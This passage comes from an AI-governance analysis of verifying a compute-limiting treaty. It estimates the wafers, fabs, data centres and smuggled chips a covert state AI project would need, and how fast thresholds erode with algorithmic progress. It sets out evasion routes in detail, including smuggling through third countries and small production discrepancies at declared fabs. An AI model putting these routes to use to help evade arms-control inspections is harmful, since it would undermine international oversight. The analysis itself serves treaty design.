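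With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the significant quantity would be fewer than ten wafers at 5 nm. Every fab scraps some wafers for ordinary reasons, such as breakage or a failed process step, so inspectors would have to see every scrapped wafer destroyed. A wafer count could serve as a significant quantity for treaties concerned with thousands of wafers, provided the parties agree to keep it up to date, but the strictest ceilings would require accounting for every wafer.

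### Which would fail first, the search for fabs or for data centres?

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden fabs are too large and complex to build today, but expect them to become feasible as a treaty's limits fall. Even then, a fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplies, so they predict that hidden data centres would become undetectable before hidden fabs did.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 m², and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one open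 study of satellite detection, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

The strictest ceiling supports their prediction. The 290 H100s needed for a 10^24 FLOP run would draw about 0.35 megawatts, and satellites probably couldn't see them. The fab that made them would be much more conspicuous. It would have to process only eight wafers, but those need the same EUV machine, the same 75 or so masks and the same hundreds of steps as 8,000 would.

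A lower limit therefore reduces the size of the fab much more than its complexity, unless the violator moves to an older process, which becomes practical at this scale. The same 290 H100-equivalents would take about 80 wafers at 14 nm or 240 at 28 nm. The 28 nm version would need about 8,300 dies and a lot of power for its speed, but a determined state could probably assemble it. A cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.3 million dies, which is infeasible. The smaller cluster would not need a hidden fab either, because many 28 nm fabs already make ordinary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave older chips to later research, but a treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to take older chips into account.

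At the other end of the table, the required size of a hidden fab is less of an obstacle than their argument suggests. Spread over a year, the 43,300 wafers for the *AI 2040* cluster come to 3,600 starts a month at 7 nm. Two of the best deep-ultraviolet lithography machines could handle that at their calculated upper limit. The main obstacles are the rest of the equipment, the foreign suppliers who would know about the purchases, and the scarcity of people who can make the process work. These numbers strongly support Koopmanschap and Barten's recommendation to track chip-making equipment as well as chips.

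The data centres for that cluster would also be hard to hide. A violator that kept each site to 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 50 sites. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so 50 more in one country would be noticeable. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them, but concealing dozens at once would be harder.

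Koopmanschap and Barten's prediction leaves out the declared fab that makes more than it reports, or makes it for someone other than the named customer. They cover this route under chip tracking, which they consider workable at any limit because inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to installation. That is true if the tracking works perfectly, but TSMC unknowingly made tens of thousands of wafers' worth of dies for Huawei in a well-run fab with good records. A treaty would have stricter rules, but the case suggests that monitoring of declared production could fail before detection of either of the hidden facilities they compare.

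Few proposals address undeclared production in detail. By one count, six of eight proposals include some form of production tracking, but only three include inspections inside fabs. One of those three appears in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

### Chips that already exist

A violator may not need to make chips at first, because many existing chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these make up about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

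A newer estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. The estimate was published in December 2026, so it may include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's did not cover.

The next table compares these stocks with fab output. The categories overlap, since a smuggled chip may also be unaccounted for, so adding them would count some chips twice.

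| Existing stock | H100-equivalents | 5 nm wafers for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025, central estimate | 660,000 | 18,900 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025, 90 per cent interval | 290,000–1.6 million | 8,300–45,800 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, from 1.5 gigawatts | 1.0–1.8 million | 29,600–51,500 |
| Accelerators from the dies TSMC made for Huawei | 0.6–1.1 million | 17,200–31,500 |
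| Chips unaccounted for worldwide | About 1 million | 28,600 |

The last row is Koopmanschap and Barten's rough guess, which counts each chip as one H100. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other roughly 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners.

Smuggled chips are well suited to a hidden project because the sales records name the wrong owner. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the smuggling routes through Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Megaspeed, a Singaporean importer already under American scrutiny, bought $4.6 billion worth of chips. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would pay for about 147,000 H100s, almost exactly the size of the smallest reference cluster. The comparison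 is rough because Megaspeed bought complete servers. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it also bought them to rent to Chinese companies, and only some of them may have entered China.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The two differ greatly for a treaty because a host government can cut off a Chinese company's access to chips it rents abroad, while chips inside China remain under the Chinese government's control.

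These stocks cast doubt on claims that inspectors would miss few chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and argue that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace. But the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 3.3 per cent of Epoch AI's 20.2 million, more than twice the hidden share predicted on Astral Codex Ten. The figures are compatible if most smuggled chips are in large data centres that inspectors could find. If smuggling stopped, waiting until 2029 would also reduce the smuggled share to 0.33 per cent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents.

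When a treaty begins, existing chips are a more urgent problem than new production. A 7 nm fab with 1,000 wafer starts a month would need almost five years to match the compute that, by Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had delivered to China by the end of 2025. Production becomes more important as existing chips wear out. One commenter in the discussion with the AI Futures Project thought most GPUs fail after about five years, and pointed out that this would badly hurt a covert project with no new supply.

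A fab that replaces failed chips can support a stock of:

stock = 12 × s × e × L

Here s is still wafer starts per month, e is the number of H100-equivalents from each wafer, and L is the life of a chip in years. With 1,000 starts a month at 7 nm and a chip life of five years, the stock levels off at about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Maintaining the 500,000 H100-equivalents in *AI 2040* would take about 720 starts a month at 7 nm, or 240 at 5 nm. Even 720 is less than 4 per cent of the 20,000 wafers a month that SMIC may be processing, so a small monthly discrepancy at a declared fab could sustain a hidden project indefinitely.

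## How fast does a wafer threshold go out of date?

A hidden project that replaced its failed chips would have the same computing power every year, but it could train better models each year if its methods improved. A wafer threshold set at the start of a treaty would then gradually become too high. Take as a starting point the 14,300 wafers at 5 nm that supply the 500,000 H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of a each year, and each wafer provides h times as much compute as a year earlier, the threshold after t years is:

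W(t) = 14,300 ÷ (a × h)^t

Better training methods, usually called algorithmic progress, account for most of the change.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by researchers at Epoch AI. It covers pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this kind:

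loss = j ÷ (n × e^(pt))^x + k ÷ (m × e^(qt))^y

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The model has n weights and learns from m words of text, and t is the year of publication, counted from a starting date. Better methods reduce the weights and text needed for the same loss at rates p and q, respectively. Training compute is roughly proportional to n × m, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(p + q) each year.

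Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed halves every 6.1 months, while the median across versions is 7.5 months. With a halving time of H months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ H) each year, which is 3.9× for the preferred version and 3.0× for the median. Their overall interval of about 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly factors of 64× to 1.5×.

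If the threshold falls threefold a year, it drops from 14,300 wafers to about 4,800 after one year and 1,600 after two. The equivalent threshold at 7 nm drops from 43,300 wafers to 14,400 and then 4,800.

Several newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× for modern models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter article, gives its author's best guess as 10× once later stages of training are included. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing ability. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope is 16× a year and a weighted average is 60×. Its forecast for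 the following year is 20×.

By contrast, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5×. He gives most weight to the cost of running models, so his figure is a less direct guide to training.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range | Wafers after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 5,700 | 2,300 |
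| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | None given | 2,400 | 400 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1,400 | 140 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 720 | 36 |

The ranges are wide because developers disclose the training compute of few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a trend line to as few as three models. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this pace would imply a 5^12-fold improvement in compute efficiency over a year, or more than 200 million times.

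The highest rates also include gains from better data, some of which an isolated project could not reproduce. Distillation, for example, can look very efficient because estimates usually count the compute for the new model but not for the better one it copies. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. A violator could do the same only with access to a stronger model, which it would probably have under a treaty that lets declared AI keep advancing.

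### Slower progress under a treaty

Part of the measured progress may depend on growing compute, and a treaty could stop that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing important innovations from small models and measuring the loss of efficiency. These innovations explained a gain of less than 10×, and the paper estimates that others added less than another 10×. The combined gain is below 100×, whereas Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000×.

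Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to methods that work better at larger scale. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. The evidence is limited because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude to models trained with 10^23 FLOP.

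A 100× gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 1.5× a year. That is a reasonable rate to assume under a treaty that freezes the scale of training, although a hidden project near the frontier would still benefit from the scale-dependent methods that developers have already found. The next table compares this rate with others. The 2× and 1.2× rates are illustrative.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Wafers after one year | After two years | After five years |
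|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4,800 | 1,600 | 59 |
| 2× | 7,200 | 3,600 | 450 |
| 1.5× | 9,500 | 6,400 | 1,900 |
| 1.2× | 11,900 | 9,900 | 5,700 |

The first row's estimate of 59 wafers is probably too low. If modern methods lose some of their advantage at small scale, each further reduction in compute is harder. Ho and colleagues likewise found no compelling evidence that developers could make extremely small models match much larger ones.

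Limiting chips would not be enough to slow progress to the lower rates. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware used to develop them. A limit of eight H100s per research team would still have allowed about half of them. The estimates cover only published experiments, so counting failed attempts would raise them, but researchers with fewer chips could also have used them more carefully. The hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

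Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research on new training methods, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. They think enforcement is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Small teams using few chips would still be hard to detect.

### Better chips from the same process

A fab can also get more compute from each wafer by making a better design on the same process. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips are the best comparison, because both use the 5 nm family and were released about two years apart. A Blackwell die is about 1.26 times as fast as an H100 die in 16-bit arithmetic. If the dies are the same size and have the same yield, compute per wafer rose by about 12 per cent a year.

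The 7 nm evidence is weaker. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 50 per cent more speed per square millimetre than Nvidia's A100, which came out about five years earlier. That is 8 or 9 per cent a year, but different companies designed the chips, so much of the difference may come from their priorities rather than progress over time.

Both comparisons suggest a rate of roughly 10 per cent a year, or h = 1.1. This is much slower than the 49 per cent yearly growth in performance per dollar in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which also reflects chip prices and, in principle, moves to newer processes. With algorithmic progress at 3× a year, better designs would lower the threshold to 4,300 wafers instead of 4,800 after one year, and to 1,300 instead of 1,600 after two.

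A new fab could improve faster than this for a while by raising its yield. If the die yield for the 910C rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the 7 nm threshold would fall from 43,300 wafers to 28,800 with no change to the chip's design.

### Replacing chips that fail

Chip failures work against a violator, because keeping a cluster running for years takes replacement chips, and so more wafers than building one for a single run. The five-year chip life used earlier came from a commenter's estimate, and Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years. The table therefore shows a range of illustrative failure rates for the 500,000 cluster. The highest, 20 per cent a year, corresponds to a five-year life.

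| Chips that fail each year | H100-equivalents to replace | Wafers a year at 5 nm | Wafers a year at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 25,000 | 720 | 2,200 |
| 10 per cent | 50,000 | 1,400 | 4,300 |
| 20 per cent | 100,000 | 2,900 | 8,700 |

Even the highest rate adds only about 780 wafers at 5 nm during a single 100-day run, but over five years it doubles the total from 14,300 to 28,600.

A project that could not replace failed chips could still become more capable. If it lost 20 per cent of its chips each year while its methods became three times as efficient, it could do the equivalent of 2.4 times as much training as the year before (0.8 × 3). Two-thirds of its chips would have to fail each year to cancel out that gain. If its methods became only 1.2 times as efficient each year, a loss of 17 per cent would be enough, so a five-year chip life, which means losing about 20 per cent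 a year, would slowly weaken the project. Cutting off replacements is therefore most effective when a treaty also restricts research.

### Does danger depend on the gap?

All these calculations assume that a particular level of AI capability is dangerous however capable everyone else's AI is. Scher and colleagues agree, arguing that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, even if those chips are a tiny share of the world's stock. They calculate that the smallest cluster needing inspection would shrink by a factor of three each year if algorithmic progress continued at its historical rate.

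Their main concern is an AI that nobody can control, which would threaten everyone even if its makers were far behind the leaders. They also doubt that stronger AI in responsible hands would always provide a defence. An attacker with a biological weapon, for example, might act before anyone had prepared for it. A model that can help someone make such a weapon is still dangerous after better models exist elsewhere.

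The AI Futures Project instead emphasises the gap between hidden and declared projects. In *AI 2040*, the hidden project has 0.25 per cent of the world's compute, and its owner is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage while declared AI keeps improving. As a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* points out, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. If both sides use the same published methods, the ratio of their chips is a fair guide to the gap. Methods that work better at large scale would widen the gap.

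On this view, the wafer threshold grows with the declared stock. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales recently have, 0.25 per cent of it would equal 35,800 wafers at 5 nm after one year and 89,400 after two. By then, the threshold based on absolute ability would have fallen to 1,600 wafers, so the two would differ by a factor of 56.

The disagreement is partly about which danger a treaty should prevent. The gap between declared and hidden projects matters most if the fear is that one government will dominate the other. It does little to reduce the risk from an uncontrollable AI or a weapon that works against a stronger opponent. An absolute threshold suits a treaty that halts AI development, especially because declared projects would stop advancing while a hidden one improved. A relative threshold suits a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, provided that declared AI keeps advancing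 and can defend against weaker systems. If negotiators are unsure of either condition, the absolute threshold is safer, though it requires much stricter inspections.

### Revising the threshold or starting low

Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors must either monitor more compute as methods improve or monitor a large amount from the start. A treaty could take the first approach by lowering its threshold regularly. If methods improve threefold a year, a threshold revised annually would be three times too high just before each revision, and one revised every two years would be nine times too high. To stay low enough for a full year, a threshold of 14,300 wafers would have to start at 4,800.

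Each revision would also need political agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, could veto the change. The emergency power is useful because progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which would cut a threshold of 14,300 wafers to about 2,000.

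Lower thresholds also make searches more expensive. Abilities that once required 500,000 H100-equivalents would need fewer than 10,000 after about three and a half years of threefold annual progress, or nearly ten years at 1.5× a year. Below that size, satellite detection becomes unreliable and the number of possible sites grows quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. More governments and companies could also afford a violation.

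Inspectors could not ignore old discrepancies either. In the first year, 1,600 missing wafers would be far below the threshold. But if the chips made from them still worked two years later, threefold progress would make them as useful for training as the original 500,000-chip cluster.

The alternative is a fixed low cap, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues chose partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. That cap is 1/500 of the reference run's compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would match today's reference run after about 5.7 years. It would take about 15 years at 1.5× a year, but only 2.7 years at 10×.

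A cap low enough to provide this buffer would prohibit much ordinary AI development from the first day. At eight 5 nm wafers, it would also be too low for inspectors to enforce with production totals. A low cap makes most sense alongside restrictions on research, which could make the buffer last for a decade or more. Without those restrictions, the parties would probably have to negotiate an even lower cap within a few years, when violations would already be very hard to detect.
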